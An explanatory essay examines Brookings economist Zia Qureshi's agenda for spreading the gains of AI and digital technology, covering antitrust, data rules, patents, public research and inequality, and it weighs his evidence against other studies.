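# Zia Qureshi's policy agenda for spreading the gains of AI and digital technology

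## What problem does Qureshi want policy to solve?

Zia Qureshi is an economist at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. He previously spent 35 years at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and his Brookings profile lists his last World Bank post as director in the bank's development economics department. Since 2018 he has argued that digital technology has come with slow productivity growth and rising inequality because policy has not kept up, and that one set of reforms could improve both. Productivity here mostly means output per hour of work, which limits how fast average incomes can grow over long periods. The reforms cover competition, data, patents, the spread of technology to smaller firms, training, social protection and tax.

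### How the agenda grew

Qureshi set out most of his later diagnosis in a July 2018 op-ed on patents, Project Syndicate's *Intellectual property, not intellectual monopoly*. He argued that strong patents protect leading firms and make new technology expensive for everyone else, and that this had helped to slow productivity growth and raise inequality. Project Syndicate's *Zia Qureshi* page lists a piece from that January in which he and the economist Kemal Derviş had already warned that inequality would hold back the economic expansion.

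In an article for *Work in the Age of Data* (2020), a book from the Spanish bank BBVA's OpenMind publishing project, Qureshi widened his argument to include competition, skills, social protection and tax. Later that year he wrote a shorter brief for American policymakers, *Democratizing innovation*, published by Brookings. Its three priorities were competition, innovation and workforce skills.

The fullest list came in February 2021, when Qureshi (2021), in *Technology, growth, and inequality*, set out five areas for national governments:

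- competition policy, including the regulation of data and digital platforms
- the innovation system, meaning patents and public research
- digital infrastructure
- education and training
- social protection

Tax had its own section in the BBVA article but was left off the list of five, although Qureshi still wanted stronger taxes on income and wealth. It was back on the list by May 2022, in his overview chapter for *An Inclusive Future?*, a report he edited, by Autor, Basu and colleagues. Qureshi also summarizes his co-authors' proposals in that chapter. The call for companies to give more weight to workers' interests is David Autor's, the more radical ideas for spreading share ownership are Kaushik Basu's, and the "good-jobs" model for developing countries is Dani Rodrik's.

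In August 2024, Qureshi and his Brookings colleague Brahima Coulibaly published an edited book, Coulibaly and Qureshi (2024), *Harnessing Technology for Inclusive Prosperity*. Their accompanying commentary, Brookings' *Turning technology into a catalyst for shared prosperity*, described AI as the next phase of the same digital revolution, likely to push inequality in the same direction if policy did not respond. Qureshi has since turned to writing about international institutions, the subject of two pieces he wrote with Coulibaly in the autumn of 2025, according to a Brookings listing. The September piece, Brookings' *Rethinking multilateralism for a new era* (2025), discusses AI as a matter for international safety rules and includes a short passage on domestic policy, about countries better managing the distributional effects of economic change. The domestic agenda therefore took shape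 between 2018 and 2024, and much of the data behind it ends before 2020.

### Why productivity slowed while technology boomed

Qureshi begins with the puzzle of why US productivity growth fell after the early 2000s even though digital technology kept improving. Growth had picked up in the late 1990s, as firms first invested heavily in the technology, but over the ten years before his 2021 paper it averaged less than half the rate of the decade before the slowdown. Some economists suspect that the statistics miss the value of free or fast-improving digital products. Qureshi accepts that they may miss some of it, but thinks the slowdown is real even after allowing for that.

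His explanation is that the technology has not spread. He relies on research from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which compares frontier firms (the 5 percent with the highest labor productivity in each industry) with the rest. Over fifteen years from 2000, labor productivity rose by around 45 percent in the frontier firms and by well below 10 percent in the others. His BBVA article had used earlier results from the same research, which showed gains of about 35 percent in frontier firms and 5 percent in the others from 2001 to 2013. He blames the gap mainly on weak competition, with patents and a shortage of skilled workers making it worse.

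Simple arithmetic shows why this matters for a whole economy. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that frontier firms start out producing 30 percent of output and that no workers move between the two groups. Then:

total growth = (0.30 × frontier growth) + (0.70 × growth in other firms)

With productivity gains of 45 percent at frontier firms and 8 percent at other firms, total productivity rises by about 19 percent over fifteen years, or 1.2 percent a year. If the other firms had managed half the frontier firms' gain, the total would have risen by about 29 percent, or 1.7 percent a year. Because most of the economy lies outside the frontier, frontier firms would have needed a gain of 79 percent to produce the same result while other firms stayed at 8 percent.

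This explains a *slowdown* only if the other firms used to do better. Qureshi says they did, and that their growth has dropped considerably. There is also a measurement problem, because the OECD researchers worked from company accounts and did not see each firm's prices. A firm that can charge more therefore looks more productive. Qureshi thinks leading firms have gained pricing power, so some of the 45 percent may reflect higher prices rather than better technology. That would still be a problem for policy, but more for competition policy than for policy to spread technology.

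### How the same process raises inequality

The gap between firms feeds into the gap between people in three ways.

**Wages.** Automation took over routine, middle-skill work such as clerical jobs, and demand moved toward higher skills faster than education and training could supply them. Between 1995 and 2015, the middle-skill share of employment in OECD countries fell by about 9.5 percentage points, while the high-skill share rose by 7.5 points and the low-skill share by 2. In the United States, workers with a postgraduate degree earned around 215 percent of a high-school graduate's pay in 2016, up from 155 percent in 1980. Pay also came to depend more on which firm people worked for, because the most profitable firms share some of their profits with their staff.

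Pay fell behind productivity, so a larger share of income went to the owners of capital. Labor's share of US nonfarm business income fell from about 65 percent around 2000 to about 55 percent around 2015. Because a relatively small group owns most capital, this shift increases overall income inequality. Qureshi cites IMF research that attributes about half of the fall in labor's share across advanced economies to technology and about a quarter to globalization.

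Returns on capital have become more unequal, as a few dominant firms earn economic rents, or profits above what a competitive market would allow. In 2014, a US firm at the 90th percentile earned a return of around 100 percent on its invested capital, more than five times the median firm's return. About twenty-five years earlier, the ratio was around two.

Qureshi takes his overall figures on income inequality from the World Inequality Database, a research project that estimates how income is distributed within each country. In his 2022 chapter, he reports that the share of national income going to the top 10 percent of Americans rose from 34 percent in the early 1980s to 46 percent. A year earlier, he gave figures of 35 and 47 percent from the same source. The increase is 12 percentage points in both cases, but the figures are estimates and can change.

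According to the 2021 paper, US labor productivity rose by about 75 percent from the mid-1970s to the mid-2010s and average real pay rose by about 50 percent, but the median worker's pay rose by less than 15 percent.

### Predistribution and redistribution

Qureshi's solution is mostly what the political scientist Jacob Hacker calls predistribution, which means changing the rules and opportunities that shape market incomes so that they are less unequal in the first place. Examples include stronger antitrust enforcement and a training account that lets a clerk learn a new trade. Redistribution uses taxes and transfers, such as welfare checks, to change the distribution of income after markets have set it. The distinction isn't always clear, since in Brookings' *Rising inequality* Qureshi counts social protection as predistribution, though unemployment benefits are transfers.

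Qureshi's central claim, in both the 2020 brief and the 2022 chapter, is that such reforms can reduce inequality and insecurity more effectively than fiscal redistribution alone. The word "alone" makes this ambiguous. He may mean that predistribution and redistribution together work better than redistribution by itself, which few people would dispute, and he does want both. But if he means that predistribution is the stronger tool, he needs to compare the two, and he doesn't do so in the 2022 chapter. The footnote to the claim credits Hacker and defines the term.

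Qureshi comes closest to offering evidence in the BBVA article. Using OECD figures, he reports that taxes and transfers offset about 60 percent of the rise in market inequality in advanced economies between 1985 and 1995, but hardly any of the rise between 1995 and 2010. By his own account, governments had cut top tax rates and squeezed social spending, so the figures show that governments redistributed less, not that redistribution had become less effective. Taxes and transfers still had a large effect in 2015, when they lowered the average Gini index in these countries (0 means everyone has the same income, 1 means one person has everything) from 0.48 to 0.31. Qureshi cites no predistribution policy with a measured effect close to that size.

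Qureshi has a better argument in *Rising inequality*. Digital technology and globalization reached all the advanced economies, yet inequality rose much more in some than in others, and he attributes most of the difference to policies and institutions. His charts use income before tax, so the differences they show arose before taxes were applied. This is a reason to think that market rules matter, but it doesn't show which rules, and the countries also differ in their industries and much else.

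The arithmetic above supports the other half of Qureshi's claim, that growth and inclusion are one agenda. A policy that brings lagging firms closer to the frontier raises total productivity, and it should also narrow the pay gap between firms. The argument is weaker for reforms that don't work by helping lagging firms catch up, such as better benefits for gig workers, though these may be worth having for other reasons. Qureshi's wording varies. In the conclusion to the 2021 paper he calls the two agendas "one and the same", but earlier in the paper he says this only of "much of" the reform agenda. In the BBVA article he grants that tax policy involves some real trade-offs between efficiency and equity.

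### Does the diagnosis hold up?

Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two US government economists, dispute the inequality estimates Qureshi relies on. Their estimates also start from tax data, but show lower top income shares before tax and a smaller rise since 1980. After taxes and transfers, they show little change in top shares. Much of the disagreement is about income missing from tax returns, such as underreported business profits, and who is assumed to have received it. If Auten and Splinter are right, inequality in the US is a smaller problem than Qureshi thinks, and redistribution has reduced it more than he allows. His figures on median pay and the wage premium for education don't depend on top income shares, so that part of his case would still hold.

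Qureshi's evidence of a US productivity slowdown may be out of date. His data end in 2019, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces them, has since reported productivity growth of over 2 percent for 2024, compared with roughly 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. One good year proves little, and faster growth would not show that technology had begun to spread, because large enough gains at the most productive firms can raise the weighted average even if other firms do not improve.

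A lasting recovery in growth would also make it much harder for Qureshi to present his reforms as a way to end a slump. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers scenarios that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a higher capital share in different ways. Growth could therefore return while inequality keeps rising, a possibility Qureshi also raises in his 2022 chapter. He would then have to defend his reforms mainly on grounds of fairness.

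Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubts that AI will affect inequality much. He makes three arguments in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality* (Atkinson 2026). AI companies sell a tool to other businesses and have to compete for customers, so they won't keep all the gains. AI won't do every job, and where it does replace workers, lower prices leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. And if AI eliminates highly paid jobs such as those of lawyers and consultants, inequality should fall, because there will be fewer high earners and the services they provided will cost everyone else less.

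The point about jobs mostly doesn't apply to Qureshi, who also expects new work to replace the old and worries about what it will pay. The point about competition depends on competition that Qureshi thinks policy has failed to protect. The point about lawyers is more interesting, and it conflicts with his view that AI will take over tasks at the top of the skill ladder more than whole jobs. But Atkinson offers no data for it, and the savings reach ordinary customers only if the sellers of AI can't keep them. Atkinson also says that inequality comes mainly from winner-take-all markets, such as those for hedge fund managers and basketball stars, and that AI won't change this. Qureshi would agree about winner-take-all markets, but he thinks digital technology has helped to spread them.

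In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* (Barr 2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gives some evidence that AI could reduce inequality and some that it could increase it. He describes an experiment in which college-educated professionals did writing and analysis tasks with and without AI. With AI, they took 40 percent less time and did work of 18 percent higher quality, and those who had done worst without it improved the most. AI narrowed the gaps between them, but they all had access to it. Barr also sketches a future in which most firms have poorer access to the best AI and fall steadily further behind the firms that have it, which would repeat Qureshi's frontier gap. Use of AI, as distinct from access to it at work, is already uneven. In the Fed's latest household survey, 43 percent of workers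 with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high-school education or less.

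## How would he restore competition and govern data in digital markets?

Qureshi thinks that digital technology tends to concentrate markets in a few dominant firms and that weak competition policy has allowed this. He wants stronger antitrust law (the law against monopolies and harmful mergers) across the economy, and new rules for data and for the largest digital platforms.

### Why digital markets concentrate

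In Qureshi's account, several forces work together. A company that enters a market early can sign up customers before rivals arrive. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so the average cost keeps falling as sales grow. Many digital products also have network effects, meaning they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. A messaging app, for example, is of little use to someone whose friends all use a different one.

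Qureshi adds the advantage of "big data" to this list but doesn't explain how it works. The usual explanation is that a search engine with more users collects more queries and clicks, which its operator can use to work out which results people wanted and improve the service, and the improvement attracts more users. A newcomer with equally good engineers may still produce worse results, because it can't get the data without the users. In his BBVA OpenMind article, Qureshi points out that data also helps firms tailor prices to each customer, so they can keep more of the gains.

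He compares some tech giants to natural monopolies, where one firm can serve a market at lower cost than several could. If that is right, breaking up a dominant platform might not achieve much, since one of the pieces could soon become dominant for the same reasons. It would then make more sense to regulate how the platform behaves, and he mostly proposes rules of that kind.

### How much market power is there?

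Qureshi's most striking evidence is the growth of economic rents. In his chapter in the report by Autor and colleagues, he writes that rents rose from a negligible share of US national income in 1985 to about one-fifth in 2015. The BBVA OpenMind article gives more exact figures of 3 percent and 17 percent, so "one-fifth" rounds up generously, but the increase is large either way.

Nobody observes rents directly. Economists usually estimate them as whatever is left over:

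rents = total income − workers' pay − (value of capital × required return)

Economists also have to estimate the required return, which is what investors would need to earn in a competitive market. If the statistics omit some intangible assets, such as software that a firm wrote for itself, the normal return on those assets looks like rent. This is a problem for Qureshi's argument because he thinks intangible assets became much more important over the same period.

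Markups raise a similar problem. Qureshi reports that markups over marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) nearly tripled at listed US firms between 1980 and 2016. The economists behind the estimate, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, put the average markup at 21 percent in 1980 and 61 percent in 2016. Prices therefore went from 1.21 to 1.61 times marginal cost, an increase of about a third. They worked this out from company accounts, using a formula that is roughly:

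price ÷ marginal cost = percentage rise in output from 1 percent more inputs ÷ share of revenue spent on those inputs

Suppose 1 percent more labor and materials raises output by 0.85 percent, and a firm spends 70 percent of its revenue on them. The ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or 1.21. If the spending share falls to 53 percent, the ratio rises to 1.60. The share might fall because the firm can now charge more, or because it has started spending more on software or marketing, which its accounts list elsewhere.

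Market concentration, the share of sales going to the largest firms, is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist and former chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reviewed the evidence in *Will Competition Be Another COVID-19 Casualty?* (2020), an essay that Qureshi cites. She calls it an open question whether the trends reflect weaker competition in most markets. Some of the research she describes finds that the most productive firms are gaining share, and that rising concentration is associated with higher output but not higher prices. Other research finds that national chains have increased local competition. When a chain opens in a town with one store, national concentration rises but shoppers in the town have more choice.

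Rose is still worried, because a firm that became dominant by being better can stay dominant by buying or excluding its rivals. That seems to me the right reading of the evidence for policy. Large firms have clearly grown, but it is uncertain how much weak competition contributed to their growth. Rules against exclusion and harmful acquisitions make sense however much it did, whereas a policy against size alone could hold back the productive firms whose technology Qureshi wants to spread.

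### Antitrust and mergers

Qureshi wants tougher antitrust enforcement, new legislation and updated guidelines explaining how agencies judge mergers. He says the guidelines should cover both horizontal mergers, which join direct competitors, and non-horizontal mergers, which join a company with its supplier, its customer or a firm in a neighboring market. Non-horizontal mergers matter in digital markets because a platform can buy a service its rivals depend on, or a small app that might have become a rival. His example is Facebook, now Meta, which bought more than 70 companies in about 15 years, including Instagram and WhatsApp.

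He also wants more money for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division, which share federal antitrust enforcement. In the 2020 Brookings brief he writes that merger filings rose by 80 percent between 2010 and 2018 while real antitrust funding fell by 47 percent. The funding figure looks wrong, because funding rose by 3 percent in cash terms, so a real fall of 47 percent would mean prices had almost doubled in eight years. He took the figure from Rose, who calculated it from data in Gaynor (2020), a paper on competition in health care that adjusts the agencies' funding for the price of legal services. With the same adjustment, Kades (2019), in *The state of U.S. federal antitrust enforcement*, finds a fall of only 18 percent, or 7 percent with a broader index of government costs.

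The corrected figure still supports bigger budgets. Gaynor shows that filings rose from 1,128 to 2,028 while enforcement actions went from 41 to 39. Based on the 18 percent figure, real funding per filing fell by more than half. Kades finds that filings without early clearance rose by 82 percent between 2010 and 2017, so the extra filings were not just trivial deals that the agencies could clear early. Gaynor proposed increasing the budget by one-third, which would have cost about $157 million a year.

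More money may not lead to many more successful cases, though. Kades notes that courts have spent 40 years narrowing antitrust law and making cases harder to prove. Qureshi agrees that the law needs to change, but he doesn't say which legal tests Congress should rewrite.

Qureshi has largely got the merger guidelines he asked for. In December 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines that cover non-horizontal deals, acquisitions by platforms and series of small acquisitions. The FTC's new Republican chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept them in force in February 2025. However, guidelines don't bind judges, and the Meta case shows how hard it is to undo a merger years later. The FTC sued in December 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had originally let through. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not proved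 a current monopoly, partly because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The ruling supports Qureshi's view that agencies need to examine deals properly at the start. But TikTok's rise counts against his argument, because it suggests that network effects and a huge store of data don't always protect the leading firm.

Giving the agencies more power also carries a risk that Qureshi's brief doesn't discuss. In an award speech, Rose (2025) warned that antitrust enforcement could become a tool of political pressure. She cited allegations that this had happened under the first Trump administration, including in an investigation of carmakers that had agreed to follow California's stricter emissions rules. Gail Slater, Trump's second-term choice to run the Antitrust Division, left in February 2026 after less than a year in the job. A larger budget would achieve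 less if companies could get a better result by lobbying the White House.

### A regulator for the largest platforms

Antitrust cases are slow and deal with one company at a time, so Qureshi suggests that the United States consider a federal unit for digital markets. It would set standards and codes of conduct without waiting for harm to be proved in court. The unit would concentrate on big tech companies with "strategic market status", such as platforms that other businesses must use to reach their customers, and spare smaller firms the extra burden. Google would be an obvious target. It also funds Brookings, as Qureshi disclosed at the book launch recorded in Brookings' *Putting Technology to Work for Inclusive Prosperity* (2024).

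The brief leaves most of the design open. It sets no penalties and no threshold for strategic market status, and it doesn't list the conduct that the codes should ban or specify whether the unit would be part of the FTC or separate from it. For details, Qureshi refers readers to other proposals, including a British expert panel's March 2019 report.

Britain has come closest to building what he describes. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained powers in January 2025 to give companies strategic market status and then set rules for them. That October it gave the status to Google in search, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms. In January 2026 it proposed its first rules for Google search, including fair ranking and more control for publishers over how Google's AI features use their work. A specialist regulator may be quicker than a court once it exists, but creating one takes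 time, and the CMA proposed these rules almost seven years after the panel's report.

The European Union moved faster with its Digital Markets Act, which Qureshi mentioned in 2022 as forthcoming. Since March 2024 the largest platforms, which the law calls gatekeepers, have had to follow a fixed list of rules, including a ban on ranking their own services above those of rivals. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million for breaking the rules. The fines show that the law is being enforced, but they're weak evidence that competition has improved, since a company can pay a fine or change a screen without losing many customers.

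The United States has no such unit. The main bill to restrict how large platforms treat their rivals failed in Congress in 2022, so that task has been left to the courts.

### Rules for data

Qureshi calls data the "lifeblood of the digital economy" and says rules are needed on its use, access, portability, openness and privacy, but he doesn't say what each rule should be. The examples below show how such rules could interrupt the loop between users, data and product quality.

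| Issue | Example of a rule | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A platform needs consent to combine a person's data from different services | Makes it harder to use data from one market to win another |
| Access | A dominant search engine shares search and click data with rivals | Lets rivals improve before they have many users |
| Portability | Users can move their history and contacts to another service | Makes it easier to leave |
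| Openness | Messaging apps can exchange messages with each other | Shares the network effect among competitors |
| Privacy | Companies may collect only the data they need | Slows the loop, but for small firms as well as large ones |

Data access addresses the problem most directly. Portability helps a person switch, but one person's search history does little to improve a rival's search engine, which needs data from millions of people. Portability matters more when people stay with a provider because it holds their records. Gaynor gives the example of hospital systems, some of which block the transfer of patients' records to outside doctors, making it harder for patients to leave. He adds that nobody has good evidence on how common this is.

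Courts and regulators are now testing access rules. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government did so in February. The Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data, and in January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how. This is difficult because search records can reveal a great deal about a person even without a name attached, but if Google removes too much, the data may be of little use to a rival.

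Qureshi's example of action on data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, but it's a poor example of a policy that helps competition. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the entry of new ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology vendors that websites use for purposes such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for EU users. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors.

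Defenders of the GDPR can reply that its purpose is to protect personal data, and that some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting too much of it. The EU wrote a separate law to deal with the power of large platforms. This is a fair defense of the GDPR, but not of Qureshi's use of it, because he cites it while arguing that data rules matter for competition. A privacy rule can help large firms because they can comply more easily and already have a direct relationship with users. Anyone following his agenda would need to pair privacy rules with access rules and check how both affect small firms.

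### Rules across borders

A platform can affect competition in many countries at once, so Qureshi wants competition policy to become more global. His proposed US unit would coordinate with regulators abroad. He also calls for international rules on digital trade, covering data flows between countries, services delivered online, privacy and intellectual property. Coulibaly added AI governance to this list at the Brookings launch.

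Neither of them says which body should write these rules or what should happen when goals conflict. For example, a country that restricts data transfers to protect privacy may also keep out foreign competitors. In July 2024, negotiators at the World Trade Organization produced a text on electronic commerce that left out general rules on data flows, and the United States did not back it. Relations over platform rules have since worsened, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. Cooperation between individual regulators looks more achievable than the broad agreement Qureshi has in mind.

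### How well do the proposals fit AI?

Qureshi expected his digital unit to deal with new competition problems as AI advanced, but he wrote the proposals with search engines and social networks in mind. AI developers also gain from data, which Tom Wheeler's *From open internet to open intelligence*, published by Brookings, treats as one of three chokepoints in the AI market. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, co-wrote one of the digital-agency proposals that Qureshi cites. Wheeler's principle of preventing bottlenecks so that AI can spread is close to Qureshi's own.

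But computing power creates a different loop. A developer with more customers earns more money, buys more computing power, trains a better model and wins more customers. Sharing data does little to interrupt this loop. Wheeler said in December 2025 that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural network effects* warns that cloud companies with close ties to AI developers, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, could limit rival developers' access to computing power or data.

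The same problem can affect a startup that builds an email or coding tool on another company's AI model, if the model's owner sells a competing tool. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* points out that the owner can set the terms on which the startup uses the model, or cut off its access. That threatens the spread of technology to smaller firms, which is Qureshi's main goal for competition policy.

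His proposal on non-horizontal mergers fits these markets well, because the worry is companies that supply their own competitors. But an AI partnership may not count as a merger. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for review under UK merger rules. A code of conduct could still require a dominant cloud or model provider to offer rivals fair terms and give notice before cutting them off.

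Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that competition pushes established firms to keep improving and encourages startups to bring out disruptive products. But a company will be less keen to build a data center if it expects the rules to make it share the center cheaply. Qureshi's idea of limiting the rules to firms with strategic market status would help, provided regulators can tell which firms those are while the market is still changing quickly.

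Regulators have so far been cautious about generative AI. Brookings reports that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services. When the CMA gave Google strategic market status, it included Google's AI search summaries but left out the Gemini assistant. Cloud computing has had more attention, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Act's gatekeeper rules.

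## How would he spread new technology to smaller firms?

Competition can push smaller firms to adopt new technology, but only if they have access to it. Qureshi wants to widen access by changing patent law, paying for more public research, helping young firms with finance and extending broadband.

### Do patents protect leading firms too much?

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from the application. In return, the inventor has to publish how it works. The usual argument for patents is that firms would do less research if rivals could copy the results immediately. In his 2018 op-ed for Project Syndicate, Qureshi argues that patents protect leading firms. He supports this with studies by the economists Petra Moser and Heidi Williams, among others, which he says find little evidence that patents boost innovation. He also links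 strong patents to fewer inventions that build on earlier ones.

Williams herself is more cautious. *Reforming the Patent System* (Ouellette and Williams, 2020) describes the evidence as "quite mixed". Moser studied inventions shown at world's fairs in 1851 and 1876 and found that many prizewinners came from countries without patent laws. So invention can flourish without patents, though those countries might have invented more with them. But Williams, Eric Budish and Benjamin Roin found that companies invest less in cancer drugs that take longer to test, which have less patent time left when they reach the market. Longer protection may therefore encourage research, although investors' impatience could also explain the pattern.

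Williams's research on human genes is also mixed. She found that one company's contractual restrictions on its gene data reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. But in a later study with Bhaven Sampat, she found that gene patents had no such effect on average. Qureshi is right that there is little evidence for patents, but there is also little general evidence against them.

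A study by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, which he cites in a footnote to the 2021 paper, supports him better. They relied on a US appeals court's random assignment of judges to patent cases, since some judges are more likely than others to strike a patent down. When the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited the invention about 50 percent more often. The increase came mainly in computing, electronics and medical instruments, and from small firms building on patents that large firms had lost. These results are close to the problem Qureshi describes, and they suggest treating fields differently instead of weakening every patent.

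### Thickets, trolls and the $500 billion

A patent thicket is a mass of overlapping patents that a newcomer must license or avoid before selling a product. Large companies can often trade licenses with each other, but a startup has little to trade. Qureshi writes that most patents serve to build such defenses, not to produce anything of commercial value. He adds that the firms with the most patents have owned a growing share of US patents since the 1980s.

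Patent trolls are firms that make money from licensing and lawsuits but don't make products. According to the op-ed, trolls bring more than three-fifths of US intellectual property suits, and they cost the economy an estimated $500 billion between 1990 and 2010.

The $500 billion comes from *The Private and Social Costs of Patent Trolls*, in which Bessen, Ford and Meurer (2011) measured how far share prices fell when trolls sued listed companies. They used the previous 200 trading days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then checked how far the price departed from that pattern in the five days around the lawsuit. Over 4,114 such events, the average fall was 0.32 percent. The losses added up to more than half a trillion dollars, roughly $120 million per event.

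That is a loss to the defendants' shareholders, and the cost to the economy may be larger or smaller. If a company pays a patent owner $10 million, for example, the owner gains that amount. Bessen and colleagues examined the accounts of publicly traded patent trolls and concluded that very little of the money reached inventors.

The Cato Institute's *83 billion patent litigation fallacy* objects that the $500 billion estimate counts the fall in a company's share price when a case began but not any recovery when it ended. Shares in the chipmaker Micron fell by 2.45 percent when one patent troll sued and rose by more than 9 percent when the case settled. The article examines only three cases, so it can't supply a better total, but it shows why the estimate is doubtful.

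Bessen and colleagues report that trolls filed 16 percent of patent suits in 2009. Part of the later jump to three-fifths came from a 2011 law that stopped patent owners from suing many unrelated companies in a single case, so they filed more cases.

Ouellette and Williams know of no research that clearly shows whether patent trolls do more harm than good. Some economists argue that trolls help small inventors sell their ideas. But Josh Feng and Xavier Jaravel found that trolls mostly buy patents granted by lenient examiners, which are more likely to prove invalid. Stricter examination would therefore deal with some of the problem, whether or not trolls are harmful overall.

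### What he would change

Some critics want to abolish patents altogether. Qureshi thinks that is too radical and proposes four changes:

- shorter patent terms, with different lengths for different kinds of invention
- "use it or lose it" rules for patents that their owners leave unused
- stricter criteria, so that only truly meaningful inventions qualify
- court procedures that don't favor patent holders excessively

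His case for different terms is that drugs need long and expensive testing, whereas companies develop software quickly and in small steps. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the profits from a software invention shrink in present value at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year. Then:

share of all possible profits earned by year T = 1 − e^(−0.3 × T)

The patent owner earns 99.8 percent of the possible profits with a 20-year term and 77.7 percent with a five-year term, a drop of about 22 percent. A drug that needs ten years of testing after the patent application would earn nothing from a five-year patent, because the patent would expire before the first sale.

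The software result is sensitive to the assumptions. If profits shrink by 10 percent a year, the shorter term removes more than half the reward. If they shrink by 30 percent a year, the loss is 22 percent, but it rises to about 40 percent if the patent takes two years to be granted and earns the owner nothing until then. Rivals also gain less than they might hope, since an invention that loses its value this quickly isn't worth much to them after five years either. They gain most when the old patent was blocking something new.

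Even within medicine, a single patent term doesn't suit every invention. Ouellette and Williams compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments. The trial for advanced cancer took three years, so a 20-year patent filed at the start would leave 17 years of protection. The trial for early cancer took 18 years, which would leave two. A small biotech company funded the first trial, and public money paid for the second. Ouellette and Williams would start a drug's protected period when regulators approve it, possibly with a term shorter than 20 years.

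### The treaty problem

The main legal obstacle to shorter patent terms is the TRIPS agreement, which Qureshi's op-ed doesn't address. The agreement sets minimum standards for intellectual property among members of the World Trade Organization. It requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing and bars countries from discriminating between fields of technology. A five-year software patent would break the first rule and probably the second. Longer terms are allowed, so governments can give drugs extra time, as the United States already does.

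Treaties also limit "use it or lose it" rules. Under the Paris Convention, which TRIPS incorporates, a country can make the owner of an unused patent license it to others. It can cancel the patent only if compulsory licensing hasn't been enough.

Stricter criteria are more practical. In 2014 the US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable, which ruled out many software patents without any change to a treaty. Governments could also raise renewal fees. American owners must pay to keep a patent in force three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after it is granted, and higher fees in every field would persuade more of them to let old patents lapse. But the richest companies could most easily afford the fees, so thickets of valuable patents would probably survive.

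Brough (2022), in *Innovation or Monopoly?*, argues for better patents and easier ways to cancel bad ones. Since 2012, companies have been able to challenge a granted patent at the patent office, which is usually cheaper than a trial. In October 2025 the office proposed rules that would block many of these challenges. A small firm facing a weak patent would then more often have to choose between paying for a license or a lawsuit.

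### Public research and digital infrastructure

Qureshi also wants governments to spend more on research. Private companies concentrate on applied work they can sell, while basic research produces knowledge that many firms can use. US public research spending fell from 1.2 percent of GDP in the early 1980s to about half that by the late 2010s. Over the same period, the public share of all research spending fell from 45 percent to less than a quarter. That share fell partly because private research grew, so its decline overstates how much the government cut back.

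In the 2020 Brookings brief, Qureshi welcomed the Endless Frontier Act, a bill that grew into the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. That law authorized large increases for research agencies, but Congress then provided much less money than the law allowed. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress largely refused. Defending existing budgets has therefore taken priority over the expansion Qureshi wanted.

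Small firms benefit from more public knowledge only if they can use it. Qureshi wants tax relief for research to reach young firms, which often make no profit and so owe no income tax. Suppose a startup that owes no tax spends $1 million on research and qualifies for a 10 percent credit. A refundable credit would pay the firm $100,000 now, while an ordinary credit would save it nothing until it owed tax. The United States provides some of this relief by letting some young firms use up to $500,000 of research credits a year to offset payroll taxes.

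He would also support joint research between firms and universities, so that smaller firms can draw on experts they can't afford to hire. And he suggests internships for people from disadvantaged groups, because American inventors come disproportionately from high-income families, while potential inventors from poorer ones, whom economists call "lost Einsteins", miss out.

Qureshi compares broadband today to electricity in the 20th century. He wants more public investment, and rules that encourage private investment, because access is much worse outside the main urban and industrial centers. In 2021, Congress did much of what he asked when it passed an infrastructure law with about $65 billion for broadband. The largest part, $42.45 billion, pays for networks in poorly served areas. But the program that helped poorer households with their monthly internet bills ran out of money in 2024.

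### Should the public get its money back?

The internet, Google's search algorithm and important features of Apple's phones all came out of publicly supported research. Qureshi thinks the government should give taxpayers a better return on such investments, mainly by closing loopholes in company tax. In the 2021 paper he adds that companies could repay research grants if their products succeed, or the government could take shares in companies that commercialize the research.

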